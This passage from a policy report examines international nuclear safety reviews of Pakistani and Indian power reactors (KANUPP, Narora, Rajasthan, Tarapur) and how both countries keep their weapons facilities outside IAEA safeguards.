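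| Ageing | Repair a leaking steam generator | KANUPP's staff plugged the tube themselves |
| Obsolescence | Replace the 1960s control computers | New equipment on order from a foreign firm |
| Operational safety | Improve safety culture | IAEA experts lectured at the plant in 1991 |
| Operational safety | Check quality assurance | A Canadian specialist found it in line with Canadian practice in 1994 |
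| Design safety | Add an emergency water supply for the steam generators | A Canadian expert had reviewed the design; installation was due the next year |
| Design safety | Add backup power | A third diesel generator was on its way |
| Design safety | Check earthquake resistance | IAEA experts judged in 1993 that, with minor changes, the plant could withstand twice the earthquake it was designed for |

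Foreigners mostly inspected, calculated and advised. The IAEA project allowed some help with buying equipment, but according to Hussain, Canada permitted investigation, assessment, diagnosis and expert services. PAEC had to make most of the hardware itself or buy it elsewhere. It replaced the control computers with equipment from a Belgian company and did not finish until 2002.

### Where safety stopped

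Canada's treatment of the fuelling machines shows how narrow the permitted help was. PAEC wanted new parts for them. While a machine is locked onto a channel, it forms part of the barrier that holds in the reactor's hot, pressurised coolant, so a failure there can release heavy water, as a broken pipe would. A hose on one of KANUPP's machines had ruptured and caused a major spill. In 1988 inspectors found growing cracks in the jaws that grip the channel, and the regulator refused to let the plant run until PAEC had made and tested replacements.

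Hussain considered it essential to replace the ageing parts. Canada helped inspect the fuel channels and remove one, but as of 1995 it had not accepted that the machine attached to those channels was a safety matter. The task was on the IAEA-backed master list, so Canada was applying its own test in addition to the IAEA's.

Hussain does not give Canada's reasons, but they are not hard to guess. Removing channel G-12 showed whether the reactor was safe to run, and left Pakistan with one channel fewer. New fuelling-machine parts would have made the reactor safer, but they would also have helped it produce more, and they were the kind of goods Canada had embargoed. Bratt also lists refuelling during operation among the features that make CANDU reactors easier to misuse for weapons. In engineering terms, though, the distinction between safety and production was weak. A trade-press report on the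 Canadian aid, quoted by Mian, included the admission that "you cannot clearly delineate between operational efficiency and safety with a nuclear reactor".

COG, which was managing the help, also complained in its report for 1994–95 that Canada's export policy was impeding the flow of information between CANDU stations. COG said it would keep pressing the government to relax the limits.

### "Imprudent"

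In May 1992 the IAEA sent Canada a report on the improvements KANUPP needed to reach an acceptable standard of safety. That November the president of Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, advised the Canadian foreign ministry that, on the limited information available, continued operation was "imprudent". Canada's ambassador passed this opinion to Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and in March 1993 staff from the regulator and the IAEA met to discuss the plant's problems.

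The Canadian view is hard to reconcile with Hussain's claim that IAEA reviews had confirmed an excellent safety record. It came from people with no stake in the plant's reputation, although they had not inspected it themselves. The two assessments differ partly because the IAEA reviews considered whether the operators followed good practice, while the Canadians considered whether an old reactor with a stuck channel and failing equipment should operate, and Pakistan kept KANUPP running.

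If Canada had withheld its help, PAEC would probably have tried to keep running the plant, as it had without Canada for more than a decade, but it would have known less about the state of the fuel channels. Martin, an anti-nuclear campaigner who also charged that the cooperation assisted weapons work, argued that Pakistan would almost certainly have had to shut the reactor, on the grounds that its pressure tubes were made of Zircaloy, an early alloy that embrittled badly. Cheadle and colleagues, who tested one of the tubes, identify a different alloy, zirconium with 2.5% niobium, and found the tube's condition satisfactory.

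### WANO's visit

In November 1994 a WANO team of 20 experts spent two weeks at KANUPP. Hussain calls their review "in-depth" and says that the plant was strengthening the weak areas they identified, but does not name those areas. Some findings from Karachi became public only after a later review, in 2017. WANO also arranged for KANUPP's staff to visit other nuclear plants.

By this time outside review had become routine. Pakistan's regulator had to arrange an independent review of the plant every five years, with experts who had international experience, and could request an ASSET mission when it saw a need.

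### Why PAEC wanted them

Fear of an accident was one motive. KANUPP stood between 20 and 30 km from Karachi, depending on the account, and the city grew from about 3.5 million people in 1972 to about 10 million in 1998. Mian doubted that any country would by then license a new nuclear plant so close to so many people. PAEC and its regulator took some risks seriously without foreign prompting, as the 1988 shutdown over the cracked jaws shows. But if safety had been the overriding concern, PAEC could have closed the reactor, which supplied under 1% of the country's electricity. It upgraded the plant instead, partly because closing it looked more expensive. By one estimate, decommissioning would have cost twice as much as the upgrade.

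Pakistan's desire for access to foreign technical knowledge explains more of its decision to invite reviewers. Hussain calls the embargo "a blessing in disguise" because it forced PAEC to learn to make its own fuel and parts. Yet he concludes that a nuclear plant must have technical support from the country that designed it, since no operator can match the designer's research and experience. Mian quotes a 1993 Pakistani newspaper report that described KANUPP as "one major window for acquiring from the West" the technology needed to build nuclear power plants. PAEC had wanted to build more plants since the 1970s but, according to Siddiqui and Qureshi, found no willing supplier until China agreed in 1990.

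Inviting reviewers also let Pakistan reduce its isolation without settling the dispute over the NPT. Canada had demanded safeguards on everything nuclear in Pakistan as a condition of normal trade. The 1990 arrangement required only that IAEA experts examine one plant, which was already under safeguards, and recommend repairs. Pakistan regained some of what it had lost in 1976 without opening any other site. Canada also had an interest in the arrangement. In Mian's view, once Pakistan had refused to shut KANUPP, the Canadian industry could not risk an accident that would damage the reputation of CANDU reactors everywhere.

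These motives fit the events from 1989 onwards better than they fit the first invitation in 1985, when Canada was offering nothing in return for a review. Pakistan set up a safety directorate that year, so the mission may have been part of a wider effort to improve its regulation. Officials may also have hoped that a good report would eventually persuade suppliers to return, but none of the published accounts explains the decision.

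KANUPP's general manager, Qamarul Hoda, later used the reviews to defend the decision to run the reactor beyond its 30-year design life. He told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn about reviews by the IAEA, WANO and COG, along with assessments by his own staff and the national regulator.

### Fifty years

PAEC shut the reactor on 6 December 2002, at the end of its design life, and spent much of the next year overhauling it, according to Dawn's *Kanupp to go operational from January*. The regulator then let it operate at limited power until PAEC had obtained more valves for an emergency cooling system. Some work begun under the Safe Operation project continued for years. *Analysis of Design Changes and Modifications to Enhance Safety Margins at KANUPP*, by Ghias, Butt and colleagues, describes a new accident analysis that PAEC and a Canadian firm, Nuclear Safety Solutions, completed for the plant's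 safety report. In October 2018 an IAEA expert mission came to advise on running the plant still longer. PAEC hoped to keep it operating until at least 2020.

The reactor's final shutdown was due at 16:41 on 1 August 2021, fifty years to the minute after its first chain reaction, according to the Pakistan Nuclear Society's *Nuclear for Sustainable Socioeconomic Development*. PAEC is now decommissioning it. The first of the two large Chinese units that succeeded it at Karachi had joined the grid earlier in 2021.

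## Why did India admit WANO years before it admitted an IAEA safety team?

NPCIL, India's nuclear power company, was a founder member of WANO in 1989 but waited about ten years before letting WANO's reviewers into one of its stations. The Indian government waited more than ten years after that to ask the IAEA for a safety team. Pakistan had hosted the two organisations in the opposite order, with the IAEA at Karachi in 1985 and WANO there in 1994.

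### The first invitation

Indian engineers took part in WANO's other activities from early on, before India hosted a review. Staff from the Madras station at Kalpakkam visited a plant near Moscow on what the Indian government describes as the first such exchange visit in the world. According to the Government of India's *National Report to the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2016), NPCIL first invited a WANO review team in 1998, "to one of its plants". The government does not name the plant or say when the reviewers came.

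The earliest review with a known location was at Narora, a station with two PHWRs in Uttar Pradesh. On 12 December 1999, Business Line's *WANO to review Narora plant* (1999) reported that the visit would take place in January 2000. The next day, India Environment Portal's *India to allow world review of Narora N-plant* (1999) reported that India had decided to "throw open" the station to international review.

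These dates are consistent if the 1998 invitation was for Narora, since a plant can easily spend more than a year preparing for a review, or if a WANO team visited another station first without press coverage. The December 1999 wording suggests a new decision, which slightly favours Narora as the first, but neither notice contains that claim. Either way, NPCIL had started inviting reviewers by the end of 1998, the year India tested its nuclear weapons.

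Narora was not an obvious plant to show off, since a fire there in 1993 had been serious enough for India to conduct a special safety review of its nuclear plants.

### Reviews at every station

By November 2012 WANO had reviewed all 20 of India's reactors, according to Business Standard's *IAEA to complete operational safety review of Rajasthan nuclear plants on Wednesday* (2012). The government's list of WANO visits from 2010 to 2015 has 16 entries, one for NPCIL's headquarters and the rest for power stations. Every station then in operation appears at least once, and Madras, Kakrapar, Kaiga 3 and 4, and Rajasthan 5 and 6 appear twice. The list mixes full reviews with follow-ups and reviews of new reactors, so two entries do not necessarily mean two full reviews. WANO's reviewers even went to reactors that India keeps outside IAEA safeguards, such as the four at Kaiga.

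The reviews were less frequent than WANO intended. Its target was one every six years before Fukushima and every four years afterwards, so a station that received its first team in 2000 would have been due for its fourth by about 2016. The Government of India's *Indian National Report To Joint 8th and 9th RM of CNS*, written in 2022, states that the first round was complete at all operating plants, the second at most, and the third and fourth at some. In 2016, the government had reported that the second round was complete everywhere. New reactors probably explain the apparent step backwards, because the second unit at Kudankulam entered commercial operation in 2017 and would have started with a first round. The pandemic also stopped WANO's reviews in India in 2020 and 2021.

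NPCIL was quicker to invite reviewers to plants that had not yet started up. In 2006 it became the first member of WANO's Tokyo regional centre to ask for a pre-startup review, and by 2022 WANO had completed six of these in India. WANO also reviewed NPCIL's headquarters in 2015 and returned in 2017, but this is weaker evidence of openness because WANO required every member company to have a headquarters review.

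### Why an operators' club was easier to accept

Neither national report explains why India admitted WANO first. The government says NPCIL hosts international reviews to "bring home learning opportunities from international peers", but an IAEA OSART mission offers much the same opportunity. The explanations that follow are therefore inferences from how the two organisations work and how India behaved.

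WANO's most obvious attraction is confidentiality. NPCIL's managers could receive harsh criticism from WANO without anyone outside the industry reading it. In its reports to other governments, the Indian government lists the stations WANO has visited but not what the reviewers found. For the IAEA's one mission, it gives the number of recommendations and the progress on each group of them. India could have kept an OSART report closed, but the IAEA announces its missions, so a government that withholds the report can expect questions about what is in it.

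India also gained more standing in WANO than a host normally gains from an IAEA visit. By 2016 about 150 NPCIL engineers had trained as reviewers, and the company had supplied about 60 reviewers for teams. By 2022 the figures were over 200 and about 65. NPCIL sent WANO between 32 and 55 reports a year on events at its plants from 2015 to 2021, and it could compare its performance indicators with those of other operators. Indian engineers in WANO inspect as well as being inspected, unlike in the one-sided inspection that India had objected to in the NPT. The contrast with the OSART programme is weaker, though, since the IAEA also recruits reviewers from many countries and sends teams to nuclear-weapon states such as France.

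WANO also has no part in safeguards, whereas the IAEA employs the inspectors who check them. In 1999 those inspectors had no right to enter the reactors that India had built for itself, including Narora's. Inviting the agency's safety staff into such a reactor would not have given its inspectors any new rights, but Indian officials might still have worried about the precedent, or about what the visitors would tell colleagues back in Vienna.

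This last explanation is plausible but incomplete. IAEA inspectors had long been visiting India's imported reactors at Tarapur and Rajasthan, so a safety team there would have set no precedent, yet India did not invite one. Pakistan quarrelled with the IAEA's inspectors over the Karachi reactor in the early 1980s but admitted the agency's safety reviewers just a couple of years later.

The two countries differed more in what they needed. After 1989, admitting IAEA reviewers to Karachi could help PAEC get Canadian technical help that was otherwise unavailable to it. India had developed its own version of the Canadian design, and its factories could make pressure tubes, steam generators and fuelling machines. NPCIL could get advice from operators of similar reactors through WANO and the CANDU Owners Group. An OSART would have brought India more publicity than WANO did but little extra engineering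 benefit, and the nuclear establishment did not seek publicity until 2011.

Also, unlike an IAEA safety review, a WANO review does not need a government's request. The press described the opening of Narora to WANO as India's decision, so ministers or senior officials may well have approved it, but they did not have to approach an intergovernmental body.

### Questions from other governments

India had become somewhat more open with other governments before Fukushima. It ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 31 March 2005. India's first report under the treaty, the *National Report to the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2007), restates in its foreword the Indian view that the Convention should cover military as well as civil nuclear power plants. The report accordingly covers all land-based nuclear power plants under the government's jurisdiction, whether or not they were under IAEA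 safeguards.

The Convention let foreign regulators question India about the safety of reactors that foreign safeguards inspectors could not visit. The regulators asked their questions in writing or in meetings, without coming to the plant. The Convention concerns power plants, so it did not open the weapons programme to them.

The 2006 separation plan removed another difficulty. Once India had decided which reactors to place under safeguards, it could invite an IAEA safety team to one of them without reopening the argument about the others. No official account gives this as a reason for the later invitation, but an OSART would probably have been easier to arrange in 2011 than in 1999, even without an accident.

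### What Fukushima changed

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. India first responded with an internal review. NPCIL set up four task forces to re-examine its plants and asked staff at every station to walk through the buildings and inspect the protections against flood and fire. The company called the exercise an interim measure.

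India had responded similarly to earlier accidents, holding special safety reviews after Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, the Narora fire, a flood at Kakrapar in 1994 and the tsunami that reached Kalpakkam in 2004. The government did not invite an OSART after any of them, so a frightening accident was evidently not enough to prompt an invitation.

The public reaction was different in 2011. NDTV, an Indian news channel, reported that the nuclear establishment faced a "deluge of questions" about its reactors. At Kudankulam, in Tamil Nadu, local people were trying to stop the start-up of a large Russian-designed reactor, and NDTV called their protests unparalleled. Meanwhile, the government wanted to expand nuclear capacity from 4,800 MW to 63,000 MW in two decades, which would put reactors near many more people.

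WANO's reviews did little to help with this problem. WANO had already sent reviewers to the operating stations and also reviewed the first Kudankulam reactor before start-up, but the protesters could not read any of the findings. The confidentiality that had made WANO acceptable to NPCIL also made its reviews nearly useless for persuading anyone who distrusted NPCIL. The government needed reviewers whom the public had heard of and who would announce their conclusions.

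NDTV attributed the IAEA review to the "prodding" of Prime Minister Manmohan Singh. It described the review as a voluntary confidence-building measure for which the Department of Atomic Energy had "gathered the courage". Official documents do not mention Singh's role. They state only that the government decided on an OSART review after Fukushima and that India made the commitment at the IAEA's 2011 general conference. NDTV's account is still believable, because India's Atomic Energy Commission, which directs nuclear policy, reports to the prime minister and would have found his prodding hard to ignore.

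The scope of the government's decision is less clear. In the Lok Sabha's *Safety Review of Atomic Stations* (2012), a record of questions in the lower house of parliament, the minister V. Narayanasamy described a decision to have Rajasthan 3 and 4 reviewed. In the Lok Sabha's *Safety Review of Atomic Power Plants* (2013), he described a decision to have "Indian nuclear power plants" reviewed, with Rajasthan as one example. In the same answer, he said there was no proposal to extend the review to all stations.

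### Why Rajasthan 3 and 4?

The two reactors are at Rawatbhata, in Rajasthan, on a site that then had five working units and two more under construction. Both are 220 MW PHWRs of Indian design that entered commercial operation in 2000. G. Nageshwar Rao, NPCIL's director of operations, told NDTV that the company wanted the lessons to apply to the type of reactor that India mainly relied on and would rely on for another half-century.

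This was a good reason on engineering grounds. India had built twelve reactors to the same basic 220 MW design, so a fault in how one station maintained its equipment might well exist at the others. The minister Jitendra Singh reported in the Lok Sabha's *Safety Review of Atomic Power Plants* (2014) that NPCIL had acted on the findings at similar units as well as at Rajasthan 3 and 4.

Rajasthan 3 and 4 were also a comfortable choice. They were already under safeguards, so the IAEA's presence there was nothing new. They were only twelve years old and belonged to the better-performing part of the fleet. The government's figures for workers' radiation exposure give some idea of the difference. In the three years before its 2016 report, the combined dose to everyone working at a reactor was around 1.2 person-sieverts a year at the older plants and half that at the newer ones. Rajasthan 2, one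 of the older reactors, stood on the same site but was not part of the review.

### Seventeen days at Rawatbhata

The OSART, the programme's 171st mission and its first to India, began work on 29 October 2012. The Hindu reported that the team had 12 members. They came from the IAEA and from Belgium, Canada, Finland, Germany, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden, and the agency estimated their combined nuclear experience at about 350 years. Canada and Romania both run CANDU reactors, which are closely related to the Rajasthan design.

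The team covered the ten standard areas and finished on 14 November, according to IAEA (2012), the agency's announcement of the results. It identified 13 good practices and made 7 recommendations and 7 suggestions.

The reviewers praised the station's use of mock-ups, which let maintenance workers practise a job before doing it in a radioactive area. They also liked its system for managing training and its programme for teaching local people about radiation. After Fukushima, the station had added backup connections for cooling water, and its operators regularly practised using them. In its main conclusions, the IAEA also described a safety culture that gave staff a sense of ownership of their work.

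The agency picked out five proposals as the most significant:

- **Fire doors.** The station should inspect and maintain them better. These doors keep a fire in one room from spreading to the next, where the backup for the burning equipment may be.
- **Cables.** It should do more to keep them in good condition. Safety equipment depends on cables for both power and control signals.
- **Surveillance tests.** It should improve the functional checks in its testing programme. Much safety equipment stands idle for most of its life, and the staff learn whether it works by testing it.
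- **Root-cause analysis.** It should analyse the causes of events more thoroughly, so that it does not miss lessons.
- **Emergency control centre.** It should upgrade the centre so that people could stay inside after an accident and monitor radiation in the surroundings continuously.

None of these findings is unusual, but two of them show the limits of self-examination. After Fukushima, NPCIL had told its stations to check their provisions against fire, and the Narora fire had happened less than twenty years earlier. Outsiders still found that the station's programme for its fire doors was failing to catch defects. The finding on root causes is also awkward, because it concerns the station's ability to learn from its own mistakes. The team praised the staff's easy access to detailed reports of past events, but suggested making the programme for learning from them more effective.

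### "Among the best in the world"

NDTV reported that the IAEA had found the Rajasthan reactors to be among the best in the world and able to withstand an accident like Fukushima. It interviewed Miroslav Lipar, who headed the IAEA's operational safety work, and reported him as saying that India had "emerged a winner with a high global safety rank". Rao concluded that "here onwards people should not have apprehensions about Indian atomic reactors."

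The IAEA's published conclusions describe managers "committed to improving" the safety and reliability of their plant, then list strengths and weaknesses. They do not rank the plant or compare it with plants in other countries. An OSART could not have supported the larger claims, because the team does not evaluate a reactor's design and so cannot establish that the reactor would survive a given earthquake or flood. The claim probably came from the team's approval of the backup cooling arrangements, which would help in an accident like Fukushima.

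Other news outlets emphasized the safety improvements suggested in the same announcement. Business Standard ran the Press Trust of India's report as *IAEA for strengthening fire safety measures at RAPS*, and the trade outlet NucNet published *First OSART Mission To India Suggests Rajasthan Safety Improvements*. Both reports also mentioned the good practices. Someone who read only the headlines in November 2012 could have thought either that the IAEA had given India a prize or that it had found a fire hazard.

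The emergency control centre nearly disappeared from the public story. The table compares where each of the five main proposals appeared.

| Proposal | IAEA announcement, Nov 2012 | NDTV | OSART main conclusions | Minister, Dec 2013 | Minister, July 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire doors | Yes | Yes, as "fire protection" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cables | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surveillance tests | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
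| Root-cause analysis | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency control centre | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The IAEA's announcement and the minister's answer of July 2014 gave only examples, so omitting the control centre did not make them false. But NDTV quoted Lipar as saying "the emergency preparedness was optimal". He was answering a question about equipment added after Fukushima, and NDTV linked his reply to backup power and cooling, so he may not have been thinking of the control centre. Viewers would still have been surprised to learn that the IAEA's report listed the centre among its most significant proposals for improvement.

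For several weeks the public had only the announcement and the interviews. On 5 December 2012 Narayanasamy told the Lok Sabha that the final report had not arrived. He mentioned good practices and possible improvements without naming any. A year later he gave a much fuller answer, which included the station's review mechanisms and its control of chemicals, two subjects that the IAEA had left out of its summary.

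### The objection about Tarapur

A. Gopalakrishnan, a former chairman of AERB, was not reassured and urged India to open the first two reactors at Tarapur to inspection instead. General Electric supplied these boiling water reactors, which started operating in 1969 and are the oldest in the country. Gopalakrishnan told NDTV that they were "totally unsafe" and that NPCIL should have closed them long before, because they were similar in type to the reactors that exploded at Fukushima.

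Rao replied that NPCIL had "no reservation" about a review of its older reactors, and that the IAEA could examine Tarapur 1 and 2 later if the government wished. The reason he gave for starting with PHWRs fairly explains why Rajasthan came first, but the government never took up the offer. Narayanasamy's answer shows that by December 2013 it was not planning reviews at all of the other stations, and Tarapur did not get one in the years that followed.

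An OSART team could have examined how the staff looked after ageing equipment, but the main part of Gopalakrishnan's complaint concerned the type of reactor, which was a matter for AERB to settle. Foreign experts had already seen the reactors, because WANO's visits between 2010 and 2015 included Tarapur 1 and 2. But Gopalakrishnan wanted an open inspection, with results that people outside NPCIL could read.

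Later events give his objection some support. In January 2020 NPCIL shut down Tarapur 1 for refuelling, and a scheduled inspection found seepage at a weld in the main cooling pipes. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment. Inspectors then found similar defects in the pipes of both reactors. That same month, hydrogen leaked from a corroded pipe and burned in the basement of the ventilation stack. Both reactors were still shut in 2022, while NPCIL considered how to repair or replace the pipes.

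NPCIL found the cracks through its own inspection programme and had upgraded the reactors several times since the 1960s, so the cracks do not show that the reactors were "totally unsafe". But if the aim was to have outsiders look where trouble was most likely, Tarapur was a better candidate than a pair of twelve-year-old PHWRs.

### The return visit

The IAEA's reviewers returned to Rajasthan from 3 to 7 February 2014, about 15 months after the mission. According to the Indian government, they found that the station had completed 79% of the actions and made satisfactory progress on the other 21%. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 3 of the 14 findings. None received the lowest grade, "insufficient progress".

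The result was good but ordinary for the programme, since nearly all findings reach one of the top two grades. By "completed", the government presumably means the IAEA's grade of "resolved", which requires more than a quick repair. Eleven completed findings within 15 months suggest that the station took the exercise seriously.

Indian officials were pleased with the station's response, and the later of two accounts praised it slightly more. In July 2014, Jitendra Singh told parliament that the corrective actions had gone well beyond the team's intentions "in some cases". Two months later, Ratan Kumar Sinha, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described the same visit to delegates in Vienna and said the station had done much more than the team intended "in many cases" (Sinha 2014, *Chairman AEC’s Statement at 58th IAEA General Conference*).

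The government has not identified the three unfinished items, but the emergency control centre was probably one of them. In 2016 the government's plans for the next three years still included emergency support centres that could withstand extreme natural events. In its 2022 report, under the heading of the Rajasthan OSART, it said that construction of the on-site emergency support centre had started after AERB cleared it. The station still lacked the centre nearly ten years after the mission, though the new building may be more ambitious than the upgrade the reviewers had asked for, which would partly excuse the delay.

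### No second mission by 2022

As of mid-2022, Rajasthan 3 and 4 were the only Indian reactors to have hosted an OSART. The government had invited the IAEA again in 2015, but to review AERB rather than a power station. Pakistan, with a much smaller fleet, had by then hosted six OSARTs.

NPCIL continued to work with WANO, whose reviewers visited Rajasthan 2, 3 and 4 in 2019 and Kakrapar 1 and 2 in 2022, once travel restrictions had eased. In April 2022 the company started using WANO's new continuous performance monitoring system at Narora and Rajasthan 2, as a trial for its other stations. The government's reports record the visits and the trial but don't include WANO's findings.

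## How did both states keep their weapons programmes closed?

Pakistan could let foreigners into its power stations at little risk to its weapons programme because it makes its weapons material elsewhere. Protecting the weapons programme was harder for India because one government department oversaw both the power reactors and the weapons work, and some fuel from both went through the same reprocessing plant. The Indian government had to decide reactor by reactor what inspectors could see.

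### Pakistan's separate sites

Safeguards cover all six of Pakistan's operating power reactors. They will also cover Chashma 5, a 1,200 MW unit that Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expects to be running by 2030.

Pakistan's first weapons used uranium from Kahuta, near Islamabad, where centrifuges raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% to 90% or more. This process does not involve a power reactor. Nayyar, Toor and Mian (1997), in *Fissile Material Production Potential in South Asia*, gave the plant's capacity as 9,000 to 15,000 separative work units a year, the usual measure of enrichment effort. If the leftover uranium still contains 0.3% uranium-235, as they assumed, a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 193 units, so Kahuta could have produced roughly 47 to 78 kg a year.

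The study also describes how Pakistan stopped making weapons-grade uranium around 1990 but kept Kahuta's centrifuges running at a lower level of enrichment. Former officials disagree about the exact year. A former army chief put the limit at 3–5%, about the level most power reactors use. But uranium enriched to 4% has already had about two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to make it weapons-grade. Kahuta was still a sensitive site in those years, and Pakistan did not open it to inspectors.

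Since the late 1990s Pakistan has also made plutonium at Khushab in Punjab, in reactors that supply no electricity to the grid. Khushab and Kahuta are outside safeguards, and a safety team at Chashma or Karachi has no reason to visit either site.

Pakistan's civil and military nuclear programmes are not completely separate, because PAEC runs both the power stations and the military reactors at Khushab. Analysts of satellite images have also identified what they believe is a reprocessing plant near the Chashma power station. However, a reviewer could spend three weeks inside the power station without going near the suspected plant.

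### One programme in India

India made its weapon-grade plutonium in CIRUS and Dhruva, two research reactors at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Mumbai. CIRUS closed in 2010 and Dhruva still operates. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates the stock at about 0.7 tonnes in the India profile in *Countries*.

BARC also worked for the power programme. After a pressure tube burst at a Canadian reactor in 1983, India's safety committee wanted to know the condition of the tubes in Indian power reactors. BARC supported research on how to inspect, adjust and replace them, according to *Safety Review of Operating Nuclear Facilities*, a history by the regulator, AERB.

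Some power reactors may have contributed plutonium to India's weapons stock. Nayyar and colleagues cite an outside estimate that India could have extracted 425 kg of weapon-grade plutonium by 1995, though the estimate does not show how much went into bombs. It includes plutonium from the first fuel discharged by five power reactors (Madras 1 and 2, Narora 1 and 2, and Kakrapar 1). That fuel had spent only a short time in the reactors, which makes its plutonium better suited to weapons.

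The reprocessing plant at Tarapur, which recovers plutonium from used fuel, handled fuel from both safeguarded and unsafeguarded reactors. In the 1990s safeguards applied there only while the plant was handling fuel from safeguarded reactors. At other times inspectors had no right to be there, although the plant used the same equipment.

### The line India drew in 2006

In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans to resume civil nuclear trade, provided that India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones. In its separation plan of March 2006, India offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards by 2014. It kept out the other eight and its fast breeder reactors.

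India sorted its reactors by location as well as function. Under the plan, a facility could stay off the civilian list because it stood within a larger site of strategic importance, even if its own work was ordinary. This helps to explain why India excluded the Madras station, which shares the Kalpakkam site with a reprocessing plant and the country's breeder reactors.

The plan's critics worried about uranium as well as reactors. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear*, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) considered how imports would affect India, which was short of uranium. If India could buy foreign fuel for its safeguarded reactors, it could use more of its own uranium in the unsafeguarded ones and, if it chose, make more weapon-grade plutonium.

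India did divide the fuel in this way. In Lok Sabha's *IAEA Safeguards* (2015), a minister told parliament that 13 safeguarded reactors used imported fuel and eight others used Indian fuel. This confirms the critics' premise but does not show that India used the extra freedom to make weapons material. The eight reactors were also short of fuel before then, and India had an ordinary reason to want more electricity from them.

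### How a reactor gets onto the list

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved India's safeguards agreement in 2008, and the agency published it as INFCIRC/754. The IAEA explained to its Board that India had asked for an "umbrella agreement", to which India could add facilities later. India decides which facilities to offer, and safeguards apply to each one from the date the agency receives written notice of it.

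IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020) lists 29 facilities with the date of each notice. Twenty are power reactors, including one long out of use and several then under construction. The other nine are fuel factories and stores. The order in which India offered the reactors was:

| Date of notice | Power reactors |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2 and 5–6, Kudankulam 1–2 |
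| March 2010 | Rajasthan 3–4 |
| December 2010 | Kakrapar 1–2 |
| December 2014 | Narora 1–2 |
| September 2017 | Kakrapar 3–4 |
| May 2018 | Kudankulam 3–4 |
| December 2019 | Rajasthan 7–8 |

A new Indian-designed reactor stays outside India's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until the government offers it for inclusion. Four reactors under construction were outside safeguards in December 2018, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018). A year later, India added Rajasthan 7 and 8 to the list of safeguarded facilities. The IAEA's document index, *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, records another addition in January 2023.

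India might also remove a listed facility from safeguards. In 2018, a minister was asked how India could leave safeguards in the national interest. He replied that the agreement had "adequate provisions" for ending them at a facility, but did not say when India might use those provisions.

Even at listed facilities, inspectors must keep inspections to the minimum needed and may not operate the plant or direct its staff (IAEA, 2008). India's additional protocol, which provides for sharing more information with the agency, took effect in July 2014. It too applies to an agreed list of facilities (World Nuclear News, *India's Additional Protocol comes into force*, 2014), so it did not open the others.

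### What remains outside in 2026

Eight operating Indian power reactors remain outside safeguards: Tarapur 3 and 4, Madras 1 and 2, and Kaiga 1 to 4. The 2015 answer names all eight, and none appears on the 2020 list. In June, South Asian Voices (2026) still described several of India's heavy-water reactors as unsafeguarded.

The eight reactors can together generate 2,400 MW. India had 24 operating power reactors with a capacity of 8,780 MW in August 2026, according to an official factsheet reported in IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026). So a third of the reactors, with just over a quarter of the capacity, were closed to inspectors. Two more heavy-water reactors under construction at Kaiga are also closed to inspectors.

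The other important reactor outside the list is the 500 MW Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam. The government announced on 7 April 2026 that the reactor had reached criticality, more than 15 years late (IPFM, *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality*, 2026). A breeder burns plutonium in its core and makes new plutonium in a surrounding blanket of uranium. The new plutonium can be purer than weapons require, even if the quality of the core plutonium is poor.

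Nayyar and colleagues applied a French breeder's production rate, 0.365 kg of weapon-grade plutonium per megawatt-year of electricity, to India's small test breeder and got about 12 kg over five years. At the same rate, a 500 MW reactor running at 60% of capacity would make about 110 kg a year and could match India's present weapon-grade stock in six or seven years. This is a rough scaling between different designs and does not show what India intends. India would also have to reprocess the blanket to extract the plutonium, and the plant it is building for the breeder's used fuel is not due until December 2029.

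India also has a civilian reason for keeping the plutonium from its heavy-water reactors separate. It plans to use it as breeder reactor fuel, as part of a long-term scheme to exploit its thorium. IPFM estimates that India has separated about 9.9 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium from unsafeguarded power reactors, with an uncertainty of more than five tonnes. IPFM calls this a strategic stockpile and does not count it as directly available for weapons. Leaving the plutonium outside safeguards gives India the option of using it for either breeder fuel or weapons.

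### Who can look at what

The table shows how the three kinds of outside scrutiny apply to the main types of facility in both countries. "None known" means neither country has made such a visit public.

| Facilities | Safeguards inspectors | Foreign safety reviewers | Foreign security reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's power stations | Yes | IAEA and WANO | None known |
| India's power reactors under safeguards | Yes | WANO; IAEA at Rajasthan 3–4 | None known |
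| India's eight other operating power reactors | No | WANO | None known |
| India's prototype breeder | No | None known | None known |
| Fuel factories on India's safeguards list | Yes | None known | None known |
| India's reprocessing plants | Only for safeguarded fuel | None known | None known |
| Reactors that make weapons plutonium (Dhruva, Khushab) | No | None known | None known |
| Military enrichment plants (Kahuta in Pakistan, Rattehalli in India) | No | None known | None known |

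In most rows of the table, a facility is either fairly open or closed to everyone. The exception is the eight Indian reactors, which engineers from foreign power companies may examine but IAEA inspectors may not.

Official documents confirm this at each station. India's 2016 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety lists WANO's visits from 2010 to 2015, and the 2015 answer to parliament confirms that the reactors were outside safeguards:

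| Station outside safeguards | Capacity (MW) | WANO visits listed, 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 3–4 | 1,080 | At least one |
| Madras 1–2 | 440 | Two |
| Kaiga 1–2 | 440 | At least one |
| Kaiga 3–4 | 440 | Two |

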